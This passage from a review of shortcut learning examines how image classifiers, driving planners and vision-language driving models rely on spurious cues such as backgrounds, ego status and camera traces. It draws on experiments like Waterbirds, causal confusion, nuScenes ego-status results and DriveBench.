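Shetty and colleagues also compared real photographs with and without cars. The road score was 0.86 in 258 images with cars and 0.68 in 149 images without, and the sidewalk score fell from 0.67 to 0.40. They then retrained the model on pictures with objects erased. After retraining, erasing a car or another object affected the road in at most 9% of images and the sidewalk in 14%. But on the real car-free photographs, the scores rose only to 0.72 and 0.46. Either the retraining removed only part of the shortcut, or streets without cars are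 also harder to segment for other reasons. Because of this second possibility, the edited images are clearer evidence of a shortcut than the real ones.

The same study tested classifiers that report which objects an image contains. The classifier for computer mice did well on ordinary images, with an average precision of 0.88 out of 1. Yet in more than 90% of cases, it scored an image higher when the mouse was erased than when some other object was erased and the mouse was kept. But some reliance on context is reasonable. Erasing a plant often changed the label of its pot to "trash can", and Shetty and colleagues note that an empty pot does look more like a trash can.

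In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues looked for small pieces of street scenes that a network wrongly associates with cars. The network, a ResNet-50, only classified whether an image contained a car, which is a simpler task than locating cars. They treated it as a black box, using only its outputs, so they trained a second network that adds up evidence from squares of 17 by 17 pixels. They then picked out the squares that counted most strongly towards "car" but showed no part of one. Many showed parts of buildings, including windows, or vegetation, kerbs or trash cans.

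They copied each square to 198 positions in its own image, one at a time, and ran the black-box network on the results. Its rate of false "car" answers rose from 10% to 20%. On average, a selected square caused a false answer in about 21 positions, compared with 12 for a randomly chosen square without a car. Scrambling the selected squares' pixels or replacing them with their average colour reduced that average to between 5 and 8, so pasted edges account for only part of the effect. The squares caused the most false answers low in the image, where cars usually are. This is good evidence that the network uses such patches, but their influence is modest, and the task was deliberately simple and used small images.

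Words in a scene can also mislead models that combine vision with language. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to photographs and asks models questions such as which country the scene shows. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 56.8%, although both models are now well behind the leading ones. Models usually follow the image when it conflicts with what they have learned from language. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, models reported the colour shown, rather than the one language would suggest, on 64% to 79% of clear images.

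### Waterbirds and the last layer

The experiments above change a model's input. Other studies examine what a misled network has learned internally, and their standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes it as 4,795 photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which a model must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. In the test set, however, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, according to *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022).

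Researchers report accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background, and focus on the worst. In *Towards Group Robustness*, ordinary training gave only 60% accuracy on the rare combinations. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% accuracy on the worst combination for Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst combination. However, Group DRO needs a background label for every training image.

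Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a much cheaper remedy. Most of a classifier turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score for each class. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
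2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that the features can't change.
3. Collect a small set of images in which the background does not predict the bird.
4. Train only the last layer again, on that set.

Suppose there are two features, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for the water type and −1 for the land type. After biased training, the score for "waterbird" might be 1 × bird + 2 × background. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background does not predict the type of bird, so retraining the final weights moves the background's weight towards zero. The same bird now gets a positive score, although its features have not changed. If the earlier layers had discarded the information about the bird, no choice of final weights could have recovered it.

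*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) repeated the experiment, and accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, about as high as Group DRO's worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on the common combinations fell only slightly. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the same method, after minutes of training on a single chip, also makes large ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds and texture.

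This rules out two explanations of the original failure: that the network sensed the birds poorly, and that it lacked the data to learn features that distinguish them. The result partly supports both remaining diagnoses. The network had the wrong category in the sense that it often sorted pictures by background, but it had also learned most of the features needed for the right category and gave them too little weight in its final decision.

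The retraining used new labelled images, and a last layer can build a useful category from features for beaks, feet and plumage that the network never combined in that way, so the result does not show that the network already had the concept of a waterbird. Retraining also has limits. In a second test in the same paper, on photographs of skin lesions, it raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch in the picture from 64% to 86%, but significantly lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) finds that a retrained last layer does much worse on coloured digits if the rare group changes between training and testing.

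Bersch and colleagues have related evidence that does not depend on new labels. They studied a Vision Transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them into a summary, which it uses to predict the class. They applied the network's final classifier to each patch separately. In some of the errors, which they call "found-but-lost", the classifier gave the right object for many patches but a different one for the summary. Both the patches and the summary had moved closer to the right answer until the last layer, where the patches continued to move closer but the summary moved away. The right class was among the network's top five guesses in 98.7% of these cases.

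Bersch and colleagues used a simple rule that sometimes swapped the model's top two guesses, based partly on how compactly the supporting patches were grouped. The rule corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. They tuned it on the same 75,000 images, so it may do less well on others, and they do not claim to know what causes the errors. Most of the accuracy lost on mismatched backgrounds came from a different kind of error, in which few patches indicated the object. Cases where the patches indicate the right category but the model chooses another therefore explain some background failures, but probably a minority.

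### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration can also be visible, as when Eykholt and colleagues used stickers in 2018 to make a classifier misread real stop signs. Rosenzweig and colleagues mention this demonstration but say that such attacks don't allow a systematic analysis of a model's failures. An attacker looks for any change that causes an error, and that change may not involve a cue the model relies on in ordinary driving.

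Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial alterations work because they exploit real regularities in the data. They call these regularities "non-robust features", meaning patterns that predict the label well but that people can't make sense of and a tiny change to the image can reverse. In their key experiment, as later papers describe it, they altered each image slightly until a network assigned it a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that looks to anyone like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures still classified unaltered photographs well. The visible content of its training pictures had nothing to do with their labels, so it must have learned from the alterations.

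If this is right, some of the patterns by which a network recognises cats are useful on every ordinary photograph and yet play no part in what people mean by a cat. That is stronger evidence of a different category than a misread background, because nothing about the object is hidden or rare. But the interpretation is contested:

- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, reasoning that a network should then be able to learn good representations from them alone.
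- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns at all and are simply blind spots of one particular network.
- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The network's category would then be closer to the human one than the experiment implies.

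### Traces of the camera

Some cues that people can't see arise without an attacker. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, for example from lens settings or JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. These traces can correlate with what a picture shows. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that in a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

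To test whether networks exploit links between an image's compression and its class, researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They made versions of the dataset that varied in how often an image received its class's setting rather than a random one. As the link became stronger, a ResNet-50 trained on the images became better at classifying test images with the same link and worse at classifying the original ones. Its features also revealed more about the compression. More surprisingly, they revealed more about resizing and the make of the camera, which the experiment had not tied to the classes, so the network seems to have become more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

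The natural links are much weaker than the artificial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and classes is 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Models trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to such traces, though their training also differed slightly in other ways. The traces only mildly affected an ordinary ResNet-50, whose deeper layers gradually lost the information about compression. When Stojnić and colleagues added blurring, greyscale and colour changes to its training, its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. They conclude that models that rely on these traces are fragile when the cameras or the image processing change.

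### From reliance on a cue to errors in use

Changing one cue alone can show that a model's decisions depend on it. How many errors the cue causes in use also depends on how often it conflicts with the right answer there:

extra error rate = share of cases in which the cue conflicts × share of those in which it turns a right answer into a wrong one

Experiments like these estimate the second factor, often for conflicts that the experimenter chose. That choice strongly affected the results of Xiao and colleagues. For 87.5% of objects, they could find a background that made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 22 points, depending on the model. On the original photographs, few backgrounds misled the model, and it needed the background to classify about 35% of them correctly. Relying on the background improved its accuracy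 on ordinary pictures, even though it made the model easy to fool.

The first factor has to be estimated for the place where the model will work. A piece of window almost never appears in the middle of a road, so the patches that Rosenzweig and colleagues moved may cause few errors in traffic. Streets without cars are common, and they made up 149 of the 407 images in Shetty and colleagues' comparison. But a mislabelled sidewalk matters only if it changes where the car goes, and none of these experiments included a system that steers.

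## Experiments on driving planners

Unlike an image classifier, a network that steers has access to traces of the driver's earlier actions in the car's speed, its recent path and even the dashboard. In recorded driving, these traces predict the next action very well because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago.

### Why more information can make a car drive worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, illustrates shortcut learning with a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard. Another learns from the same images with the dashboard masked, so it has to learn to brake for a pedestrian. Both reproduce the recorded braking well, but the network trained with the lamp visible learns to brake only when the lamp is already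 on. When that network drives, the lamp stays off because nobody has pressed the pedal, so the network doesn't brake.

The lamp predicts braking only while the expert is driving. In the recordings, the expert's last action influences both what the sensors register now and what the expert does next. Once the network drives, the last action is its own, so the lamp is no longer a reliable guide to good driving. De Haan and colleagues distinguish p(A | X), the probability of the expert's action A given what the sensors show, X, from p(A | do(X)), the probability of A if someone set X directly. Putting a pedestrian in the road would make an expert brake, but switching on the lamp would not. A model that predicts whether pedestrians will cross could make the same mistake by relying on the car's speed, since drivers slow down for people who step out.

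The lamp example is only an illustration, and the experiments used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the team drew the previous action on the screen as a small number and compared networks trained with and without it. The networks that saw the number needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on new recordings better than the other networks but scored worse when they played. Since the two sets of networks differed only in the added number, this is good evidence that the number caused their worse play.

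*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan's team had inserted the misleading cue by hand, in simplified environments. It studies the case where the cue arises naturally, when a network sees several recent observations and can infer the previous action from them, and calls this the copycat problem.

The driving evidence in de Haan's paper is less direct. It comes from the comparison mentioned earlier between networks with and without the car's past positions, which Wang and colleagues trained to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network with past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread). Causal confusion would explain this, but so might ordinary overfitting to the extra inputs. We can't tell which from this comparison, because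 nobody varied the past positions independently of the scene.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then let it act using different subsets of inputs and keep the subset that earns the most reward. On the two control tasks, this method identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. The method requires acting in the environment or asking the expert about new situations, because the recordings alone do not show which inputs are the true causes. More recent methods get that information from other sources. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people looked to steer a network's attention towards the relevant parts of the scene.

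### The stopped car that stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a case of causal confusion that nobody had deliberately introduced. Their network drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. It received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and learned from an automated expert with access to the simulation's exact state.

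The expert often stopped at red lights or behind other cars. The recordings contain ten samples per second, so a 30-second stop produces about 300 examples of zero speed with no throttle, and only about one of the expert pulling away. A network can therefore predict the expert's actions well by applying no throttle whenever its speed is zero. Codevilla and colleagues call the result the inertia problem, in which the car stops for a good reason and then fails to start again.

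The experiment compared networks trained on 10 hours of driving with networks trained on 100 hours. For routes without traffic, the table gives the percentage each network completed and the percentage on which it ran out of time.

| Test conditions | Completed, 10 hours | Completed, 100 hours | Timed out, 10 hours | Timed out, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
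| Familiar town, new weather | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| New town, familiar weather | 66 | 72 | 13 | 8 |
| New town and weather | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |

When both the town and the weather were new, training on ten times as much data made the network far more likely to run out of time. We would expect this if more examples of the same kind strengthened a shortcut. But the extra data helped slightly in the new town under familiar weather, and each figure averages only three runs. Because a timeout can also mean that the car was merely slow, Codevilla and colleagues separately measured the share of routes on which the car had stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. This share also grew with the amount of data.

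Two networks that differed only in the random seed used in training failed in different ways in dense traffic. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when nothing was in the way. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 similarly differed from one another when the images changed.

Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well partly fixed the problem. This encourages it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be moving, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and rely less on the speed input. In the new town and weather, the share of completed routes rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but hardly changed in moderate traffic. Some cars still got stuck. The improvement suggests that the camera image had contained enough information for the car to set off again.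 Giving a stuck network a false speed while leaving the image unchanged would have been a more direct test.

### A shortcut that helps

Some shortcuts make a car drive better. Many planners in CARLA receive target points, which are map positions spaced along the route in the correct lane. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that nearly all the leading planners strongly tended to steer towards the next target point.

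Steering towards the target point compensates for a weakness of imitation learning. Experts rarely stray from the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to return to it. When a planner has drifted towards the kerb, its view of the road is one that was rare in training, but it will still return to the lane if it heads for the target point. Heading straight for the point fails where the road bends before it, because the direct line cuts the corner.

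Steering toward the target point is a shortcut, because the planner should steer by the shape of the road, and the point only tends to lie in the right direction. But a planner that lost this habit without gaining another way to correct its errors would drive worse. How harmful a shortcut is depends on how often its cue misleads the model and on what the model would do without the shortcut.

### Planning without cameras

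The best-known shortcut in recent driving research involves *ego status*, the car's own speed, acceleration and steering. Researchers found it on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives commonly used for open-loop tests. These tests scored a planner by the average distance in metres between its planned positions and the recorded ones over the next three seconds (the L2 error), and by how often the planned path would have hit something.

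*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small, simple planning network that receives the car's past path, speed and similar data, but no camera images or laser scans. The network's average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners that processed the whole scene.

The past path made the comparison questionable, because a human driver had produced it and the other planners did not use it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed it. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only speed, acceleration, yaw angle (the direction the car is pointing) and a navigation command. They compared it with two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, each tested with and without ego status, and with a rule that keeps the car going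 straight at its current speed.

| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Crosses road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |

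Ego-MLP matched or beat both camera-based planners on L2 error and came close to the best collision rate. Without ego status, the camera-based planners had larger L2 errors than a rule of driving straight ahead. This is because nuScenes consists mostly of driving straight ahead (73.9%, by Li and colleagues' count), where keeping the same speed and direction is usually enough.

The two standard measures also barely penalized plans that left the road, so Li and colleagues added the measure in the last column. Ego-MLP did almost twice as badly on it as UniAD with ego status, but only a little worse than VAD. So cameras did contribute something, but the standard measures barely reflected it. The new measure is approximate, because cars can legitimately cross some of the marked edges.

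Ego-MLP's score reveals a weakness in the test, but it cannot show that camera-based planners ignore their cameras, because Ego-MLP uses no camera images. To investigate that, Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images. VAD's perception of objects and the road broke down completely, but its plans hardly got worse. Changing the speed input altered the plans drastically, and setting it to 100 metres per second produced absurd ones.

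The results with blank images are stronger evidence of shortcut learning than the results with altered speeds. A sound planner should respond to a change in speed, because speed is a core cue for how far the car will travel. A car that continues at 10 metres per second will be 30 metres further on in three seconds. But speed is a poor guide to whether the car should stop, and no sound planner would carry on much as before after losing sight of the road.

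### Was the model or the test at fault?

Planners without cameras fail on harder tests, as we would expect if nuScenes was too easy. On Bench2Drive, AD-MLP, which has no camera input, completed none of the routes successfully and had a driving score of 18.1, according to figures that Löwens and colleagues cite. UniAD, which uses cameras, completed 16.4% and scored 45.8. Every Bench2Drive route begins with the car standing still, so a planner can't use the car's initial speed to predict what to do next.

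NAVSIM's developers removed scenes that a planner could handle by keeping a constant velocity. On the remaining scenes, the constant-velocity rule scored 20.7 out of 100. A simple network given only ego status, similar to Ego-MLP, scored 66.4, compared with 83.4 for UniAD and 94.8 for the human drivers. The network still did much better than the constant-velocity rule, but ego status alone was no longer enough to match a planner that could see the road.

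These two benchmarks differ from nuScenes in both scoring and scenes. *DriveE2E* (2025) helps separate the effects of the two, because it ran open-loop and closed-loop tests on a more varied set of traffic situations. AD-MLP had the largest L2 error of the planners in the open-loop test and also drove worst in closed loop, with a 1% success rate. An open-loop test can therefore expose a planner that ignores the scene, if the scenes are varied enough. *DriveE2E* still treats closed-loop testing as essential.

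The nuScenes test was clearly flawed, since a planner that cannot drive scored top marks on it, but the models had a problem too. VAD learned from the same collection that supplied the test, with the same excess of straight driving, so training favoured the same rule that scored well on the test. The blank-image experiment shows that VAD had largely learned that rule.

### What a planner can do from memory

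Harder benchmarks can also have gaps. In the experiment with stored impressions described earlier, Löwens and colleagues' planner scored within three points of a camera-based planner on NAVSIM without information about the current traffic.

At each test moment on NAVSIM, the planner received the car's velocity and acceleration, a navigation command and up to ten memories from other drives, recorded within 20 metres of the car's position. Each memory was a compressed list of numbers that the original camera-based network had computed from its images, stored with the car's position and direction when it took them. No two memories came from the same drive, and most dated from weeks before or after the test moment. They could show the road layout and how crowded the place tends to be, but not whether the light was red at the test moment.

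| Input to the planner | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Ego status only | 72.9 |
| Ego status and a detailed map | 86.6 |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 |
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 |

Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the planner had correctly stopped at a red light or before a crosswalk that it could not see. In most of them, the human driver had already begun to brake by the test moment, and this showed in the velocity and acceleration. A memory of a crosswalk ahead then made it reasonable to keep braking. This closely resembles the brake lamp case, because the planner was inferring the driver's decision from its effects. Each plan covers only four seconds, so the planner seldom has to make a new decision. The planner also drove more slowly where dense traffic was likely, which reduced its progress somewhat but helped it avoid collisions.

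Closed-loop tests largely removed this advantage. The RealEngine simulator can replay some NAVSIM scenes and let the planner drive in them. In open loop, the planner with memories did as well as the one with cameras (87.1 against 86.6). When it had to drive, it fell behind (72.3 against 88.2), and the gap grew when the simulator added vehicles and other hazards (28.1 against 53.8). The RealEngine tests used only a few dozen scenes. On the 30 Bench2Drive routes involving pedestrians or cyclists, the planner with memories succeeded on 3% and the one with cameras on 37%.

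However, letting a planner drive does not always show whether it reacts to traffic, because the test must also include traffic that requires a reaction. On another closed-loop benchmark, with mostly straight routes and runs of up to 56 seconds, the two planners scored 32.2 and 36.4.

Memorising the test locations does not explain the camera-based planner's performance. Löwens and colleagues retrained it without any recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it there. It scored 42.7 on the harder second version of NAVSIM, compared with 39.0 when its training had included the city.

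The experiment shows that a planner can score high on NAVSIM while blind to every other road user. None of these results show that camera-based planners ignore traffic, however. On Bench2Drive, using cameras instead of memories raised the score by 26 points, which would be very unlikely if the planner had ignored the cars in view.

### Attempts to remove the ego-status shortcut

Two recent projects with the same lead author tried to make planners depend less on ego status. Both modified VAD and then tested the modified planner by corrupting its speed input.

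In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) attribute planners' reliance on ego status to their architecture. Many planners mix ego status with the camera features early on, so the planning module can easily rely on it instead of the scene. Their system, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that plans from the scene without ego status and another that also uses ego status. A further module combines the two, weighting each according to features of the scene. On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had an average L2 error of 0.47 metres, compared with 0.61 for VAD, and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.28%.

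Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, start from the statistics of the training data. Their concern is that a shared context, such as an intersection, can make two things occur together without one causing the other. The standard correction is called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, z) × P(z), summed over all contexts z

Suppose that half of all recorded moments are at intersections and half are on open road. The car ahead is braking in 90% of the moments at intersections and 10% of those on open road. At intersections, the driver brakes 80% of the time if the car ahead is braking and 60% if it isn't. On open road, the figures are 40% and 20%. The car ahead therefore makes a difference of 20 percentage points in either context. But when the two contexts are pooled, the driver brakes in 76% of moments when the car ahead is braking and 24% when it isn't, so a model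 that ignores context estimates a difference of 52 points. Weighting both contexts equally, as the formula requires, gives 60% and 40%, which recovers the true difference of 20 points.

This calculation works because the context is known, whereas CausalVAD has to guess it. CausalVAD runs an already trained VAD over the training data and sorts its internal descriptions of objects, road features and other road users into 19 clusters, which serve as stand-ins for contexts. Added modules then estimate how much of each description the contexts predict and subtract that part. CausalVAD had an L2 error of 0.54 metres and a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.74 metres and 0.44% for a small version of VAD. On turns, which are rare in nuScenes, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. The clusters may not represent the contexts that matter, since they come from a model that had learned the associations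 the method is meant to remove.

Both teams report that their planners are much more robust to a false speed. The table gives the average L2 error in metres on nuScenes.

| Planner | True speed | Speed set to zero | Ratio | Speed set to 100 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.61 | 5.54 | 9.1 | 14.93 |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 | 4.08 | 8.7 | 5.06 |
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 | 6.94 | 9.4 | 18.31 |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 | 4.80 | 8.9 | 6.01 |

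The new planners do much better when the speed is set to 100 metres per second (360 km/h), but no car in the data drove that fast. When the speed is set to zero, their errors still grow about ninefold, nearly as large a proportional increase as in the planners they improve on. The increase in metres is roughly 30% smaller, so most of the sensitivity to speed remains.

A planner given a speed of zero should plan a shorter path, so it is hard to say how much the plan should change in this test. A better test would keep the speed correct and change the scene, for instance by adding an obstacle ahead of a fast-moving car, then check whether the plan changes. Closed-loop results suggest a real but modest gain. On Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD completed 19.2% of routes and CausalVAD 19.4%, compared with 16.9% for VAD.

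### Auditing a finished planner

Both of those methods require retraining, whereas *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect shortcuts in a planner that is already trained. This is the audit whose argument about training statistics came up in the discussion of the three diagnoses.

Suppose drivers slowed down near mailboxes in every recording, whatever the city or weather. An auditor could delete one object at a time from the planner's internal list and measure how far the plan moves. Deleting either a mailbox or a pedestrian would move it. The auditor could then check whether an object's influence varies between sunny and rainy scenes, on the theory that true causes have stable effects, but the mailbox's influence would be as stable as the pedestrian's. The auditor could not use the recordings to tell the two apart, just as a model's training data give it no basis for preferring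 one of two cues that always agree.

The argument is sound as far as passive recordings go. Rather than experiment by removing mailboxes from streets, Guo and colleagues bring in outside knowledge about which objects could physically affect the car. For each object they calculate a plausibility score:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and π measures how much the object's expected path overlaps the strip of road the car is about to use. The urgency τ rises as the time to a collision gets shorter, and ω is a weight for the object's type, higher for pedestrians and cyclists. An object's suspicion score is its influence on the plan divided by the largest influence in the scene, multiplied by 1 − ρ. A further factor raises the score if the object's influence varies between environments. The audit flags objects that score above 0.5, unless their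 ρ is 0.6 or more.

A car directly ahead, detected with a confidence of 0.9, has a ρ of about 0.9, so the audit does not flag it, however strongly it affects the plan. A mailbox beside the road has a ρ of zero, and the audit flags it if its influence is more than half the largest influence.

Guo and colleagues first tested this on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner that they had programmed to brake for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunshine. The audit scored 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Using influence alone scored 0.50, and using unstable influence scored 0.14, partly because it could not detect the mailboxes. These results support the logical point. However, they are a weak test of the plausibility score, because the scenes and the score use much the same definition of irrelevance, based on whether an object is in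 or near the car's path.

On real roads the score is open to several objections:

- It equates being a reason to slow down with being able to collide with the car. A bus unloading children beside the lane gets a ρ of zero if it is stationary and outside the car's path, yet a careful driver slows down for it. The audit would class such caution as a shortcut.
- It depends on the detector. Suppose a stopped car blocks the lane but the detector reports it with a confidence of only 0.3. With a type weight of 1, its ρ is 0.3. If it is the most influential object in the scene, its suspicion score is 0.7, and the audit flags the one object that the planner most needs to heed.
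- It considers only the present moment and the near future. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes flags a slow, distant vehicle that is about to cut in.

They then audited SparseDrive, a published camera-based planner, on 81 moments from nuScenes. Deleting an object scored as relevant moved the plan about nine times as far, on average, as deleting one scored as irrelevant (0.046 versus 0.005). By this measure, the planner mostly responded to the relevant objects.

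Guo and colleagues also stress that the most influential irrelevant object in each scene moved the plan by 0.048 on average, as much as a typical relevant object. This compares the maximum for irrelevant objects with the mean for relevant ones. Each scene contained about 50 objects, most of them rated irrelevant, and the largest effect among so many will be well above the average even if the planner has no systematic shortcut. A fairer comparison would have used the most influential object of each kind.

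When Guo and colleagues removed the flagged objects, SparseDrive's L2 error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take this small change as evidence that L2 error cannot detect reliance on the wrong objects. But the rise could also mean that some of the flagged objects were useful. Closed-loop tests might show which explanation is right, but Guo and colleagues leave them to future work.

### Perception or planning

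Few of these failures come from failing to recognise something. Ego-MLP has no object categories that could be wrong. VAD could detect vehicles and map the road when its cameras worked, but blanking the cameras hardly affected its plans, so the part that chose the path made little use of what the other parts had recognised. Of the three diagnoses, the closest fit for VAD is a decision that ignores a sound category. If SparseDrive's suspect objects are shortcuts, it too detected the objects but gave them the wrong weight.

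The cause of the inertia problem is harder to identify. Codevilla's network has no separate list of detected objects, so we can't directly check whether it failed to detect that the light had turned green or detected the change and failed to act on it. Training the network to estimate speed from images helped, which suggests that without this training it made too little use of such visual cues, and perhaps never learned some of them.

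Codevilla and colleagues made one observation about perception, which was that their network reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were common in the training data. The network may have learned too narrow a category of vehicle, or it may have had too few examples of the rarer vehicles. Nobody ran an experiment to distinguish these explanations, such as repainting a common model in a rare colour.

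If a concept is a way of sorting cases, then a planner that sorts situations into those that call for braking and those that don't has a concept too. The brake-lamp network's concept is badly wrong, since it agrees with the expert on every recording but disagrees as soon as the network drives. Ego status gives VAD a milder version of the same defect. These planners are therefore evidence that imitation can teach the wrong reasons for acting, but they are much weaker evidence that a network trained to recognise pedestrians, cars or roads ends up with categories that differ from ours.

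## Experiments on driving models that use language

A planner trained only on recorded driving learns what matters on a road only from what the recorded drivers did. A model pretrained on text and images from the internet has also had school buses, roadworks and people waiting to cross in its training data, along with much of what people write about them. Engineers hoped that this knowledge would help such a model handle rare situations on the road. *EMMA* (2024) describes how Waymo, a robotaxi company, adapted Google's Gemini model for driving. The resulting model, EMMA, treats each driving task as a question about camera images and answers in plain text, even when the answer is a planned path.

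Researchers also hoped that a model that can write would explain its driving. A vision-language-action model takes images and text and outputs actions, often with a written explanation. If the explanation names the right causes and the model's chosen path depends on that explanation, the model probably uses something like human categories to drive. Several recent experiments test these two conditions.

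### How a model produces an explanation and a path

Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, works in three steps, which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) sets out:

1. A vision-language model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent movements and a text prompt.
2. It writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing.
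3. A separate network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into a path. In every layer it can draw on what the vision-language model has computed about the images, the car's movements, the prompt and the explanation.

The two parts have different training objectives. The vision-language model learns to reproduce reference explanations. The action expert receives (1 − t)ε + ta, a blend of random noise ε and the recorded action a, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. Neither objective rewards a path for following the explanation. If the car's recent movements are enough to predict the path, the action expert can predict it without using the text.

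NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a process for labelling driving clips with sound explanations. It finds the moment of decision in each clip and excludes causes that appear only in later frames, to limit causal confusion. But a good explanation may still have no effect on the driving. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some designs the model generates both the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not depend on the text.

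### Answers without pictures

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether 12 models need to see a road to answer questions about it. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions and 17 settings: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and no visual information. The table gives percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what another road user is doing, where guessing would score about 33%.

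| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Four of the seven models did about as well with a black image as with a clear one. The questions helped them by giving the camera and the object's position in the picture, from which a model can guess how the object is likely to be moving. Models also favoured common answers. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own next move. They rebalanced the options, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" however the image was damaged.

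On questions about the car's own next move, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed when the image was blacked out, falling from 25.5% to 24.0%. This result is not very informative, because its accuracy with the image was already close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Most models became less accurate when the question mentioned the damage, and some then replied that they could not tell. The models could often recognise a damaged image but seldom said so unprompted.

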